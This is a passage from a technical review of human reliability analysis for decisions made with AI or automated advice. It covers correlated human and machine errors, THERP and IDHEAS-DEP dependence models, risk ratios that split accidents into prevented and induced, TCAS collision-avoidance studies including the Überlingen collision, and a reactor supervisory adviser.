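| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.10 | 0.21 |
| 0.8 | 0.34 | 0.20 | 0.22 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

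The third row uses the response rates that Berger and colleagues found across ten datasets. With these rates, which come from other tasks, the 14-point gain disappears even when the errors are independent.

Dependence is most harmful when people are good at judging advice. If they cannot tell right advice from wrong (q + r = 1), *J* drops out of the formula, so designing an AI with different weaknesses from theirs would achieve nothing. The formula assumes that *q* and *r* are fixed, which is doubtful if the cases that mislead the AI are also those in which people find its errors hardest to recognise.

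### Three sources of dependence

Shared inputs are the simplest reason for a person and an AI to be wrong together. Suppose a faulty level sensor misleads both the operator and the AI in 0.2% of accidents, and that they otherwise err independently, the operator in 2% of accidents and the AI in 1%. Without the sensor fault, *J*, the probability that both are wrong, would be 0.0002. The fault adds 0.002, making *J* eleven times as large.

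The shared input can be information the person supplies rather than a sensor reading. In Swain and Guttmann's example, a taxpayer takes records to a firm that prepares tax returns. If a record is wrong but believable, the firm cannot catch the error, however good its arithmetic. Similarly, when an operator types a description of an accident into an AI system, any mistake in the description will reappear in the advice.

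A person and an AI can also fail together because the same cases are difficult for both, even if they use separate sensors and never communicate. Suppose that half of the laboratory's hazards are easy to spot and half are hard:

| | Easy hazards | Hard hazards | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| person misses | 5% | 35% | 20% |
| AI misses | 10% | 50% | 30% |
| both miss | 0.5% | 17.5% | 9% |

Within each column the errors are independent, but overall the pair misses 9% of hazards instead of 6%. If the AI instead missed 50% of the easy hazards and 10% of the hard ones, its average would still be 30%, but the pair would miss only 3%. An AI whose weaknesses differ from people's therefore catches more of the hazards that people miss than an equally accurate AI with the same weaknesses.

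The remaining source of dependence is the AI's influence on the person. Someone who has seen the advice may stop looking for hazards when the AI reports none, or may look only in the places it mentions. Engineers would like to eliminate shared inputs and shared difficulty, but eliminating influence would make the advice useless, because influence is also how right advice corrects a wrong judgement.

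All three sources can produce the same excess of cases in which the person and the AI are both wrong, but they have different remedies. A separate sensor deals with a shared input. Developers can reduce shared difficulty by training the AI on cases that people get wrong. Making people commit to a judgement before they see the advice limits the advice's influence on that first judgement, but not on the final decision.

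### A computer that marks mammograms

*Human-machine diversity in the use of computerised advisory systems* (Strigini, Povyakalo and Alberdi, 2003) modelled shared difficulty and influence together in breast cancer screening. A computer marks features on a mammogram (an X-ray film) that might be signs of cancer. A specialist, called a reader, then decides whether to recall the patient for more tests. The model covers only patients who have cancer, so a failure always means the reader did not recall someone with the disease.

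Modeling a cancer screening system from its parts is useful because trial results do not carry over directly to practice. Fewer than 1% of screened patients have cancer, so a trial of reasonable length has to include a far higher proportion of cancers, and this may change how the people reading the scans behave. With a model of the parts, an analyst can replace the trial's mix of cases with the mix found in practice.

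Their parallel model follows the intended procedure, in which the reader studies the films alone, then looks at the computer's marks and reconsiders. There are three possible errors:

- M: the computer does not mark the cancer;
- D: the reader does not notice it;
- C: the reader examines the right feature but judges it harmless.

The cancer escapes detection only if M and D both occur. The reader alone classifies whatever either of them has found, so

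P(failure) = P(M and D) + P(C, and not both M and D)

Radpour's 6% is only the first term. If the reader also misjudged 10% of the detected features, the probability of failure would be 0.06 + 0.1 × 0.94 = 0.154. The computer's help with detection does not reduce these errors of judgement.

The first term also depends on how difficulty varies between cases. If the computer and the reader work separately on each case, then

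P(M and D) = P(M) × P(D) + covariance

The covariance measures whether the computer and the reader are likely to miss the cancer on the same cases. For each case, analysts take the computer's probability of a miss minus its average, do the same for the reader, and multiply the two differences. The covariance is the average of these products. In the laboratory example it is 0.03, which accounts for the rise from 6% to 9%. It is negative when the computer tends to do better on the cases that the reader finds harder.

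Strigini and colleagues nevertheless found the parallel model unsuitable. Readers may not detect and classify in separate steps, so D and C are hard to measure. Readers may also treat a feature differently if the computer found it, and they may look at the computer's marks first despite their instructions. The reader's work is then no longer independent of the computer, even on a single case.

### The sequential model

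The sequential model makes no assumption about how the reader thinks. It uses only the reader's probability of failure after the computer has marked the cancer and after it has missed it. For each class of cases *x*, let

- p(x) be the share of cases in that class;
- m(x) be the probability that the computer misses the cancer;
- s(x) be the probability that the reader fails when the computer has marked it;
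- u(x) be the probability that the reader fails when the computer has missed it.

The difference t(x) = u(x) − s(x) is the importance index. It is 0 if the reader does equally well in both situations, and 1 if the reader is right exactly when the computer is. Summing over the classes gives

P(failure) = Σ p(x) × [s(x) + m(x) × t(x)]

Strigini and colleagues illustrate this with hypothetical figures of a realistic size:

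| | Easy cases | Difficult cases |
|---|---|---|
| share in the trial | 80% | 20% |
| share in the field | 90% | 10% |
| computer misses, m | 0.07 | 0.41 |
| reader fails after a mark, s | 0.14 | 0.40 |
| reader fails after a miss, u | 0.18 | 0.90 |
| importance index, t | 0.04 | 0.50 |
| overall probability of failure | 0.143 | 0.605 |

The probability of failure is 0.235 in the trial and 0.189 in the field, where difficult cases are rarer. The developers could then cut the computer's misses tenfold on either the easy or the difficult cases:

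| Computer | Its own miss rate in the field | Failures of reader and computer in the field |
|---|---|---|
| as tested | 0.104 | 0.189 |
| tenfold fewer misses on easy cases | 0.047 | 0.187 |
| tenfold fewer misses on difficult cases | 0.067 | 0.171 |
| no misses at all | 0 | 0.166 |

Improving the computer on difficult cases prevents about eight times as many failures as improving it on easy cases, because readers do almost as well on easy cases when the computer misses the cancer as when it finds it. A developer who ranked the two versions by the computer's own accuracy would wrongly choose the one improved on easy cases. Easy cases are nine times as common, so improving them reduces the computer's miss rate more, by over half.

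Eliminating the computer's misses would reduce the probability of failure by only 0.023, from 0.189 to 0.166. The remaining 0.166 is the average of *s*, the reader's probability of failure after a correct mark, and only a change in the reader can lower it. This estimate assumes that readers would treat a perfect computer as they treat the present one, but they might become less attentive as it improved.

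The same total can be split into averages and a covariance:

P(failure) = average s + (average m) × (average t) + covariance of m and t

With the field figures, this is 0.166 + 0.009 + 0.014 = 0.189. An analyst who knew only the averages would get 0.175 and leave out more than half of the harm from the computer's misses. The covariance is positive because the computer's miss rate is higher in the difficult cases, where a miss also affects readers more.

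### What the importance index cannot tell

The importance index does not show whether readers would do better without the computer. In the event tree's notation, it equals (1 − h)(1 − q) + hr, so it rises both when wrong advice misleads more readers and when right advice corrects more of them. On the difficult cases, *s* is 0.40 and *u* is 0.90. These values fit both readers who would fail 90% of the time alone and whom the computer only helps, and readers who would fail 40% of the time alone and whom the computer only misleads. The failure probability with the computer is 0.605 in both cases, which is a decrease from 0.90 in the first and an increase from 0.40 in the second. Only measuring how often readers fail without the computer can distinguish the two cases.

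A high index can appear even when readers ignore the computer. Suppose a class contains equal numbers of clear and faint cancers. The computer and the reader each miss 10% of the clear ones and 90% of the faint ones, independently on each case. In the whole class, readers fail in 82% of the cases that the computer misses and 18% of the others, so *t* = 0.64. But even a perfect computer would leave the readers' failure probability at 50%. Strigini and colleagues therefore suggest calling *t* a coherence index when the data cannot rule out such hidden differences in difficulty. Experimenters can separate the computer's influence from these differences by showing the same films with correct marks to some readers and incorrect marks to others.

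### The beta factor

Equipment also fails together, and PSA has standard ways to account for this. The IAEA, the United Nations' nuclear agency, defines a common-cause failure as the failure of several components through shared root causes. In practice, the term covers significant dependencies that the event and fault trees do not already show. An analyst who knows that one sensor feeds both the operator and the AI should therefore include that sensor in the fault tree as a basic event, and use a common-cause model only for the remaining dependencies.

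The simplest such model uses a beta factor, written β, which is the fraction of a component's failures that come from a shared cause. If two identical pumps each fail with probability Q, then

P(both fail) = βQ + ((1 − β)Q)²

With Q = 0.02 and β = 0.1, the probability that both pumps fail is 0.0023, almost six times the 0.0004 for independent pumps. Engineers can estimate β from failure records, or from a checklist of how well design and maintenance separate the components.

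A person and an AI do not have a single β because they are not identical components. The shared sensor in the earlier example causes 9% of the operator's errors but 17% of the adviser's. The checklists for pumps and valves also cover the wrong factors. An operator and an AI share no hardware, but they may have learned from the same procedures and simulated accidents.

The beta factor (β) represents shared inputs reasonably well, if somebody can estimate it. It cannot represent the advice's influence on the operator, which can prevent errors as well as cause them. It also cannot represent an AI that is strongest on the cases people find hardest, because β is never negative.

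### THERP's levels of dependence

Human reliability analysts usually apply dependence to successive actions, such as an operator setting one valve wrongly and then another. THERP gives five levels. Yang and Park (2026), in *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data*, write them as a single equation for the probability of failing the second action after failing the first:

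P = D + (1 − D)k

Here *k* is the error probability for the second action by itself, and *D* is the degree of dependence.

| Level | D | P when k = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| zero | 0 | 0.01 |
| low | 1/20 | 0.06 |
| moderate | 1/7 | 0.15 |
| high | 1/2 | 0.5 |
| complete | 1 | 1 |

The values of *D* are judgements. Swain and Guttmann tried a scale on which low dependence meant about 0.25, but dropped it because the step from zero to low was much too large. They also rejected a logarithmic scale because it made double errors seem unbelievably rare. They called the final values interim, but analysts have used them unchanged for more than four decades.

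Yang and Park have begun to test the values with data from student operators who started up a simulated reactor. (Professional operators rarely made errors on this simplified simulator.) For eight pairs of actions, Yang and Park estimated degrees of dependence from 20% to 100%, mostly well above THERP's low and moderate levels. The data are thin because each estimate depends on only one or two students who failed both actions, and one of the two estimates of 100% comes from a single student. At least one student failed both actions in every pair, so the data cannot show how often dependence is zero.

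THERP also covers one person checking another's work, which is closer to advice. Swain and Guttmann recommend assuming more dependence when two tasks are close in time, place and function, and when the people have similar status, training and responsibility. An AI's diagnosis appears at the same time as the operator's and concerns the same accident, which suggests high dependence. But an AI has nothing like an operator's status or responsibility, which suggests low dependence. The guidance gives no way to weigh these factors against each other.

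If the analyst picks a level anyway and treats wrong advice as the first failure, with *k* equal to the operator's *h*, the equation gives the same probability of failure after wrong advice as the event tree, with q = 1 − D. After wrong advice, the operator therefore keeps 95% of right judgements at low dependence and 50% at high dependence.

The handbook has matching equations for success, in which success on the first action makes success on the second more likely. Applied to right advice, they lower the operator's error probability from *h* to (1 − D)h, so r = D. The two results add up to q + r = 1 at every level of dependence. As the break-even analysis showed, such an operator cannot tell right advice from wrong, so an adviser that errs more often than the operator can only do harm. No level on THERP's scale describes an operator who rejects most bad advice and accepts most good advice.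 High dependence gives q = r = 0.5, the values that Lee and colleagues assumed for skilled reactor operators.

Under complete dependence, the person fails whenever the AI does, so if the AI is wrong in 30% of cases, the person must fail in at least 30%. Someone who would fail in only 20% of cases alone could reach that rate if the AI's advice influences them, but not if the two merely find the same cases difficult, because the person's errors could then coincide with at most two-thirds of the AI's. Herberger and Boring compared THERP with the full range of dependence in probability theory and found that THERP does not cover that range consistently. Swain and Guttmann also left out negative dependence, in which failure on one task makes failure on the next less likely, because they thought it was rare in the cooperative atmosphere of a nuclear plant.

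### IDHEAS-DEP

The NRC's newer guidance replaces general levels with specific reasons. Kichline, Xing and Chang (2021), in *Integrated Human Event Analysis System Dependency Analysis Guidance (IDHEAS-DEP)*, ask how one human failure event changes the conditions for the next. The analysis has up to three steps:

1. The analyst checks whether the two events share a function or system, personnel, a location or a procedure, or occur close together in time. With no such link they are independent. If both depend on the same faulty procedure and nobody has a chance to recover, the second failure is certain.
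2. For each link, the analyst looks up how much it raises the probability of the second failure. This gives a rough screening value.
3. For a more precise value, the analyst repeats the IDHEAS-ECA calculation under the worse conditions.

The screening rule combines the second event's own error probability, P₂, with the values for the links, d₁, d₂ and so on:

P = 1 − (1 − P₂)(1 − d₁)(1 − d₂)…

An analyst could apply this rule to an operator with a 0.01 probability of misunderstanding a leak, treating wrong advice as if it were an earlier human failure. The tables give 0.05 for an event that biases the crew towards a wrong strategy, and 0.3 for one that leaves them with a wrong picture of the situation. The probability of misunderstanding the leak then rises to 0.06 or 0.31, respectively. With a single link, the rule is THERP's equation with *d* in place of *D*, but the analyst now has to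 justify the value of *d*.

The analyst can also leave out a link if there is a reason to, such as another person or a different kind of evidence that could correct the crew's wrong belief. An AI that used separate sensors might count as such evidence after a human error. Its benefit would be limited, though, because leaving out a link only returns the error probability to 0.01.

This limit is deliberate. Kichline and colleagues calculate only increases in error, and note that current practice gives no credit for an earlier success. For successive human actions this is a cautious rule, since opening one valve correctly may do little to help with the next. For an adviser it amounts to setting *r* to zero, so any adviser whose wrong advice is sometimes believed must appear harmful. With h = 0.01, a = 0.02 and q = 0.7, F is 0.016, and the adviser appears to make failure about 60% more likely.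 If right advice corrected 90% of wrong judgements, F would be 0.007, and the adviser would prevent almost a third of failures.

### Dependence that lowers error

Cheng and Mosleh (2025), in *Human Error Dependency Treatment in Human Reliability Analysis*, argue that dependence often comes from shared organisational or design factors, which analysts have neglected. They proposed Bayesian networks to represent such causes. Cheng, Ramos and Mosleh (2026), in *Bayesian belief network-based HRA dependency analysis*, turn the proposal into a method that distinguishes three relations between human failure events:

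- In sequential dependence, people need to attempt one action only after a particular outcome of another.
- In static causal dependence, one condition, such as a confusing procedure, affects both actions. The outcome of the first action is then evidence about that condition.
- In dynamic causal dependence, the outcome of the first action changes the conditions for the second, for example by raising stress.

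Cheng and colleagues work through a static case in which three operators, after a total loss of AC power, have to follow a procedure and then open steam relief valves by hand. Stress and poor teamwork can affect both tasks. Before the tasks begin, the probability of degraded teamwork is 0.438 and that of degraded stress conditions is 0.333. If the operators communicate successfully while following the procedure, both probabilities should fall slightly, because success is more likely in a calm and effective team. The calculated values are 0.430 and 0.323, and the probability of acting on the wrong component falls by about 2%, from 0.000457 to 0.000447.

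In applying Bayes' theorem, the paper mistakenly divides by 1 instead of 0.987, the probability of the observed success. The correct probabilities are 0.436 and 0.327, so the effect is even smaller than the published 2%. Observing a failure to communicate would change the probabilities far more. With the same table of probabilities, it would raise the probability of degraded teamwork to 0.60 and that of degraded stress conditions to 0.79.

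Unlike in IDHEAS-DEP, an earlier success can lower the probability of a later error in this method. The operators' success lowers it only by indicating that conditions were already good. Right advice changes the decision itself, so an adviser needs its own node, as in the three-node network for an advised decision.

The static relation does suit two successive decisions that rely on the same AI diagnosis. Consider an operator with h = 0.02 and q = r = 0.5, and an adviser with a = 0.01. Suppose that a wrong diagnosis persists and makes the advice wrong on both decisions. The operator fails with probability 0.51 after wrong advice and 0.01 after right advice, which gives 0.015 overall. A failure on the first decision raises the probability that the diagnosis is wrong from 0.01 to 0.34. The probability of failing the second decision is then

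0.34 × 0.51 + 0.66 × 0.01 = 0.18

This is 12 times the 0.015 that an analyst would use for independent decisions, and slightly above THERP's moderate level. It would be higher if the operator's own mistaken belief also persisted.

An analyst can represent all three sources of dependence by extending the same network. A node for the shared sensor points to both the operator's own judgement and the advice. A node for the difficulty of the case points to the judgement, the advice and the final decision, since difficulty may also affect how well operators recognise bad advice. The arrow from the advice to the final decision represents influence. The extended network needs more data. If the sensor can be working or faulty and the case easy or difficult, *h*, *a*, *q* and *r* may each need up to four values, for a total of up to sixteen instead of the original four.

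## Accidents prevented and accidents caused by advice

Such a network gives a single probability of failure for each decision, however many probabilities it contains. That figure does not show how many accidents the advice prevents and how many it causes.

### Success paths

A success path is a set of working equipment and human actions that is enough to prevent the accident. If its normal cooling fails, the small cooling plant has two success paths. Either the pump line works, or the operator opens the valve and the gravity line works. The accident happens only if every success path fails, so each cut set contains at least one failure from each path.

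Advice can open a success path, for instance by suggesting running a fire hose from the river when no procedure mentions it. It can restore a path by pointing out the pin that is holding the valve shut. It can also close a path, for instance by recommending using water from the roof tank to fight a small fire elsewhere on the site. The tank is then empty, so the gravity line will not work. This does no harm if the pump starts normally, so such advice can go unnoticed for years.

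### Unresolved and induced risk

The risk ratio is the probability of an accident with an advisory system divided by the probability without it. EUROCONTROL's *Report on RA Downlink Contingency Tree Study* (2007), which the technology company QinetiQ prepared for the European air traffic organisation, derives the ratio by sorting events into four groups:

| | No accident with the system | Accident with the system |
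|---|---|---|
| No accident without it | A: safe either way | B: induced |
| Accident without it | C: prevented | D: unresolved |

The risk ratio is (B + D)/(C + D). Its unresolved part, D/(C + D), covers accidents that were already under way and that the system failed to prevent. Its induced part, B/(C + D), covers accidents that would not have happened without the system. The ratio is 0 if the system prevents every accident and causes none, and above 1 if it causes more accidents than it prevents.

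For an advised decision the risk ratio is F/h, so a ratio below 1 is the break-even condition in another form. The two parts are

unresolved = 1 − (1 − a)r

induced = (1 − h)a(1 − q)/h

With h = 0.02, a = 0.01 and q = r = 0.5, the unresolved part is 0.505 and the induced part is 0.245. The advice caused about a third of the remaining failures, although the total ratio of 0.75 looks like a modest success.

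A much better ratio can hide even more. The figures below are invented, and start from 1,000 accidents that would happen with no system:

| | System 1 | System 2 |
|---|---|---|
| prevented | 900 | 980 |
| unresolved | 100 | 20 |
| induced | 0 | 80 |
| risk ratio | 0.1 | 0.1 |

System 1 needs to get better at resolving dangerous situations, while System 2 needs to stop interfering in safe ones. Other safety improvements would also affect their ratios differently. Suppose such improvements cut the original accidents from 1,000 to 100. System 1 would then leave 10 accidents, and its ratio would still be 0.1. System 2 would leave 2 accidents unresolved but would still cause about 80, because safe situations would be as common as before. Its ratio would rise to 0.82 even though the system itself had not changed.

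Investigators cannot use accident records to separate the accidents that advice prevented from those it caused. The records include only accidents that happened with the system in place, so investigators must work out what would have happened without it. Simulation avoids this problem because an engineer can run the same event with and without the system.

### An adviser in the cockpit

Engineers have studied the accidents prevented and caused by advice most thoroughly for the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), which warns pilots of other aircraft. TCAS uses fixed rules rather than AI, but it is a useful precedent for AI advice because radars have recorded how pilots respond to it and researchers have modelled the consequences.

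TCAS sends radio queries to nearby aircraft and uses the replies to track their distance and height. It first issues a traffic alert, 20 to 48 seconds before a possible collision. If the danger becomes urgent, it issues a resolution advisory 15 to 35 seconds before the possible collision, instructing the pilot to climb, descend or limit vertical speed. If both aircraft have TCAS, the systems coordinate their advisories so that, for example, one pilot is told to climb and the other to descend. The pilots still have to fly the manoeuvre, and can decide not to.

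### Should controllers see the advisories?

The 2007 study concerned a proposal to show the advisories to air traffic controllers as well. A controller normally learns of an advisory only when the pilot reports it or the aircraft leaves its assigned altitude. Until then, the controller may give an instruction that contradicts it. A display could prevent such contradictory instructions, but it could also prompt controllers to intervene when TCAS is already resolving the situation.

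EUROCONTROL used a contingency tree, which is in effect a fault tree with a collision as its top event. The analysts avoided the name "fault tree" because two aircraft can collide even when all the equipment works as designed and everyone follows the correct procedures once the danger arises. One event in the tree represents whether the new display is present, so setting its probability to 1 or 0 gives the collision risk with or without the display.

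The tree covers close encounters, in which a change of height could bring two aircraft together. About 5.5% of these are true collision courses. In half of those, the controller has already misjudged the situation, so any instruction they give will be a bad one. In the other half, an instruction might help.

Each pilot has a 98.6% chance of being willing to follow a TCAS advisory and a 99% chance of being willing to follow the controller. Of those willing to follow either, 91% prefer the advisory. Together, these figures give a pilot who receives contradictory advice a 90% chance of following TCAS and a 10% chance of following the controller. If two aircraft are on a collision course and one follows TCAS while the other follows the controller's contrary instruction, they collide 4.6% of the time.

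The display adds further branches. When both aircraft have TCAS, the advisory reaches the controller in time to be useful in 70% of cases, and the controller then notices it 99% of the time. The analysts guessed that controllers would intervene in half of the encounters that were still heading for a collision and in 10% of the others. They also guessed that 5% of new instructions would contradict the advisory.

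TCAS alone has a risk ratio of 1.18% in this model, of which 0.48 percentage points are induced. It prevents about 99.3% of the collisions that would otherwise happen, but it causes about 40% of those that remain. The next table shows what the display does to 1,000 of these remaining collisions:

| Type of collision | TCAS alone | TCAS and display |
|---|---|---|
| TCAS failed to prevent it | 593 | 509 |
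| TCAS caused it | 407 | 347 |
| TCAS would have prevented it, but the display led to it | 0 | 71 |
| no danger until the display led to it | 0 | 24 |
| total | 1,000 | 951 |

The display prevents 144 collisions and causes 95. This small net gain depends heavily on the guesses. If controllers intervened in 15% rather than 10% of the encounters that TCAS had under control, the induced collisions should rise by about half and cancel the gain. EUROCONTROL called the calculation preliminary and said the result was not clear-cut.

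The choice of baseline matters too. TCAS and the display together have a risk ratio of 1.12% compared with having no TCAS. If the display made collisions 50% more frequent than with TCAS alone, the ratio would still be about 1.8%, which looks excellent. The analysts therefore compared the display with TCAS alone.

A companion study, EUROCONTROL's *ACAS RA Downlink* (2007), also examined benefits and harms separately. It looked for ways the display could reduce existing risk (the "success viewpoint") and for design flaws and equipment faults that could undermine that benefit (the "failure viewpoint"). It concluded that a display meeting its safety requirements should greatly reduce clashes between controllers' instructions and TCAS manoeuvres, but left open whether this would significantly improve overall safety.

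### When one pilot does not respond

Advice to one pilot can become dangerous because of what another pilot does. At MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, Espindle, Griffith and Kuchar (2009), in *Safety Analysis of Upgrading to TCAS Version 7.1*, simulated 500,000 encounters based on US radar data. They counted near mid-air collisions, in which aircraft pass within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. The results when both aircraft have version 7.1 are:

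| Pilots' response | Unresolved | Induced | Risk ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| both follow the advisories | 1.28% | 0.31% | 1.59% |
| one follows, the other ignores them | 5.34% | 4.27% | 9.61% |

When one pilot ignores the advisory, the risk of a collision that the advice fails to prevent grows about fourfold, and the risk of a collision that the advice causes grows about fourteenfold. The pilot who obeys may be manoeuvring towards an aircraft that is not moving as the software predicted.

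These figures also show roughly what partial compliance costs. Suppose each pilot complies with probability *c*, independently of the other, and the risk ratio is 100% when neither complies. The overall ratio is then

c² × 1.59% + 2c(1 − c) × 9.61% + (1 − c)² × 100%

This is about 4% at 90% compliance and about 17% at 66%. Most of the increase comes from encounters in which neither pilot responds.

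The ratios also depend on the traffic. An earlier simulation using an encounter model based on European traffic gave about 20% for one unresponsive pilot, twice the US figure. Aircraft in the European model changed height more often during encounters, which makes it harder for TCAS to predict where they will be.

A third aircraft can also turn good advice into bad. Billingsley, Espindle and Griffith (2009), in *TCAS Multiple Threat Encounter Analysis*, simulated a million encounters in which one aircraft with TCAS met two others without it. They focused on the roughly 250,000 that activated the part of the software for handling several threats at once, and compared the results with the same encounters without the third aircraft:

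| Near mid-air collisions | One other aircraft | Two other aircraft |
|---|---|---|
| unresolved | 316 | 700 |
| induced | 203 | 1,055 |

Some increase is unavoidable because there are two aircraft to hit instead of one. But the induced cases grew fivefold while the unresolved ones only doubled. In one example, TCAS issued an advisory to descend, which avoided the first aircraft but led to a near-collision with the second. Such encounters make up only about 1% of those in the radar data. A PSA may miss this kind of accident if its event trees follow one initiating event at a time, because an action that is right for one accident may remove a success path for another.

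### Why average compliance misleads

The mixture formula uses the same compliance rate for every encounter. Londner and Moss tested this assumption in *Bayesian Network Model of Pilot Response to Collision Avoidance System Resolution Advisories* (2018), using radar records of 80,955 encounters, mostly near large US airports. They counted a pilot as complying with a "climb" or "descend" advisory if the aircraft reached at least 400 feet per minute in the right direction within 15 seconds.

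Pilots complied in 56% of encounters overall, but the rate varied widely:

| Encounter | Compliance |
|---|---|
| "descend" advisory | 77% |
| "climb" advisory | 44% |
| approach to parallel runways | 45% |
| advisory reverses the current climb or descent | 29% |
| reversal during a parallel approach | 7% |

The researchers used these records to build a Bayesian network that calculates the probability of compliance from five features of an encounter. They applied it to nearly four million simulated encounters, where average compliance was 66%. Using the network's probability for each encounter, instead of 66% for all of them, raised the risk ratio by 21% when both aircraft had TCAS and by 11% when only one did.

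The average compliance rate overstates how many collisions the advisories prevent, because pilots tended to comply less where compliance would have prevented more collisions. Suppose half of all encounters are harmless and half are dangerous, and that pilots comply in 80% of the harmless ones and 52% of the dangerous ones. The average is 66%, which implies that pilots ignore 34% of advisories, but they ignore 48% of those in dangerous encounters. This is the same kind of covariance that raised the failure probability in the mammogram model.

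The 21% may overstate the effect. The simulated encounters in which compliance mattered most were typically head-on, but the compliance rates used for them came partly from real encounters during routine procedures, when the pilots could probably see the other aircraft and safely ignore the advisory. Pilots facing a real head-on threat might comply more often. Londner and Moss acknowledge this mismatch, which arises because dangerous encounters are too rare to estimate compliance rates from them alone.

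It also means the compliance rate is not an estimate of *r*. An earlier analysis they cite found that 51% of US advisories came when the aircraft already had a standard vertical separation of 500 feet. A pilot who ignores one of these has not necessarily made a mistake. To estimate *r*, researchers would need encounters in which the pilot's own plan would have led to a collision.

### Überlingen

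On 1 July 2002, a Boeing 757 and a Tupolev 154 collided near Überlingen in southern Germany. *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), by the German accident investigators BFU, lists 71 deaths. Both aircraft had TCAS, which had given the crews compatible advice.

EUROCONTROL's *Collision risk due to TCAS safety issues* (2010) sets out the sequence of events. Both aircraft were level at 36,000 feet on converging courses. The controller told the Tupolev's crew to descend to 35,000 feet. As they began to descend, TCAS issued them an advisory to climb, but they kept descending as the controller had instructed. TCAS issued the Boeing's crew an advisory to descend, and they followed it. Both crews then received stronger advisories in the same directions, and the controller repeated the instruction to descend. The aircraft collided at 34,890 feet.

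Either adviser alone would probably have prevented the collision. A simplified comparison of the possible manoeuvres shows why:

| | Boeing stays level | Boeing follows TCAS and descends |
|---|---|---|
| Tupolev stays level | collision | Boeing passes below |
| Tupolev follows the controller and descends | Tupolev passes below | collision |
| Tupolev follows TCAS and climbs | Tupolev passes above | Tupolev passes well above |

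With no TCAS on either aircraft, the Boeing would presumably have stayed at 36,000 feet while the Tupolev passed about 1,100 feet below. The accident was therefore induced by the definition above, although no advisory was wrong in the usual sense. "Descend" was good advice for the Boeing as long as the Tupolev did not descend too. An analyst cannot assign such an adviser a fixed *a* without modelling what the other people involved will do, including whose advice they will believe.

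TCAS might still have prevented the accident by reversing its advisories. Version 7.0 could do this, but not while two manoeuvring aircraft were at the same height, and these two stayed level with each other as they descended. Version 7.1 checks whether an aircraft is following its advisory and can reverse sooner. In simulations with one unresponsive pilot, Espindle and colleagues found that the upgrade lowered the induced part only from 4.49% to 4.27%.

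Version 7.1 also replaced the advisory "Adjust vertical speed, adjust" with "Level off, level off". The old wording always meant that the pilot should reduce the rate of climb or descent, but some pilots did the opposite. In French airspace in 2003, the crew of a climbing Airbus received the old advisory and almost doubled their rate of climb. They came within 300 feet vertically and 0.8 nautical miles horizontally of another aircraft. If the Airbus crew had responded correctly, the other aircraft would not have received an advisory.

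### Compliance today

The accident investigators also found that international regulations on how pilots should respond to advisories were ambiguous, according to FlightGlobal's *Only the crew of 757 involved in Ueberlingen collision avoids criticism*. *Resolution advisories* (2025), from the Swiss aviation regulator FOCA, now clearly states that pilots must act on an advisory immediately, even if it contradicts air traffic control.

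Many pilots do not follow TCAS advisories. In *What's Going On Up There?*, Drozdowski and Michalski report on radar data from nine million flight hours in Europe. They classified 38% of advisories as followed, and in 58% the pilots either did not respond or flew in the opposite direction. *TCAS Needs Your Help!*, a reminder from the international controllers' federation (IFATCA), gives the share of opposite manoeuvres in the same study as 34%. Compliance was much better 12 seconds after the advisory, but pilots still flew almost a third of advisories incorrectly.

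These figures do not prove that compliance has worsened, because EUROCONTROL's 2010 report used different criteria. It found that pilots flew 55% of climb and descend advisories correctly around airports and 65% at higher altitudes. *Assessment of Pilot Compliance with TCAS RA Using Radar Data* also notes that the newer study did not examine why pilots failed to comply. FlightGlobal reports that EUROCONTROL considers the study "not well placed" to determine directly whether incorrect responses reduce safety. The 2007 tree still looks optimistic, since it has 98.6% of pilots responding to advisories.

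ACAS X, the successor to TCAS, chooses its advice from tables that a computer has calculated in advance, rather than by following rules that engineers wrote by hand. The calculation uses a probabilistic model of how aircraft move, and weighs the risk of collision against the disruption from unnecessary alerts. On airliners, pilots still have to carry out the advisories, so their compliance matters as much as before and can even affect which advisory is best. Londner and Moss note that software designed around a standard pilot may choose "climb" when "descend" would be safer in practice because pilots are more likely to obey "descend".

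### A reactor system that ranks success paths

Fault trees and event trees can also be used to generate advice. *A New Layer to the PRA* (Guler Yigitoglu, Muhlheim and colleagues, 2018), from Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the United States, describes a supervisory control system for plants with several small reactors. When a component fails, the system searches for success paths and ranks them. It would carry out some actions itself and advise the operator on others, such as reducing reactor power.

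Success here means avoiding an automatic shutdown rather than an accident. A shutdown is normally safe, but it interrupts production and puts demands on the safety equipment. At the Virgil C. Summer plant in South Carolina in 2008, a valve controlling water flow to a steam generator began to oscillate. An operator took manual control, the flow dropped to zero, and the shift supervisor ordered a shutdown. The proposed system is meant to find an alternative to shutdown before that point.

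It first matches the fault to a basic event in a fault tree and updates the event tree. It then works backwards through the branches, checks which components are available, and lists the paths that avoid a shutdown. The fault trees use live data on the condition of the equipment. For a turbine valve that drifts towards its closed position, the options are:

| Option | Likelihood of success | Result |
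|---|---|---|
| do nothing | 1.0 | automatic shutdown |
| shut down one reactor in a controlled way | 0.90 | half power |
| reduce water flow and power | 0.89 | reduced power |
| send steam around the turbine while reducing power | 0.89 | reduced power |
| move the faulty valve back | 0.10 | full power |

Ranking the options by likelihood alone would favour doing nothing, so the system also simulates how close each option would bring the plant to a shutdown and combines the two rankings. A separate protection system can shut down the reactors whatever the supervisory system does. The paper demonstrates the method on two faults, but it gives no risk ratio because it does not estimate accident frequency with and without the system.

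It would be a mistake to estimate the ratio of accidents prevented to accidents caused using the advisory system's own event trees and fault trees, because an error in the trees would distort both the advice and the assessment of it.

For example, suppose the small plant's pump line and gravity line share the roof tank, which is empty one time in a thousand, but the adviser's fault tree omits the tank. The pump line has just failed, and the operator has time to try either the gravity line or a fire hose from the river, which works 92% of the time. The adviser calculates a 94% chance of success for the gravity line and recommends it. But an empty tank causes about 5% of pump-line failures, and in those cases the gravity line cannot work either. The gravity line's true chance of success is therefore about 89.5%, so the hose is the better choice. An analyst who checked the advice with the same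 fault tree would also get 94% and conclude that the adviser had chosen correctly.

Ranking makes such errors more likely to matter, because a path whose chances the model overestimates tends to rise to the top of the list. The Oak Ridge system's simulation could show that a path cannot carry enough water, but it would show a missing shared cause only if its developers had included that cause.

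## Experiments on how people respond to right and wrong advice

Lee and colleagues had to assume values for *q*, the probability that a person keeps a right judgement after wrong advice, and *r*, the probability that a person corrects a wrong judgement after right advice. An experiment can measure both if it records, for each decision, what the person thought before the advice, whether the advice was right, and what the person finally decided.

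### Why the first judgement matters

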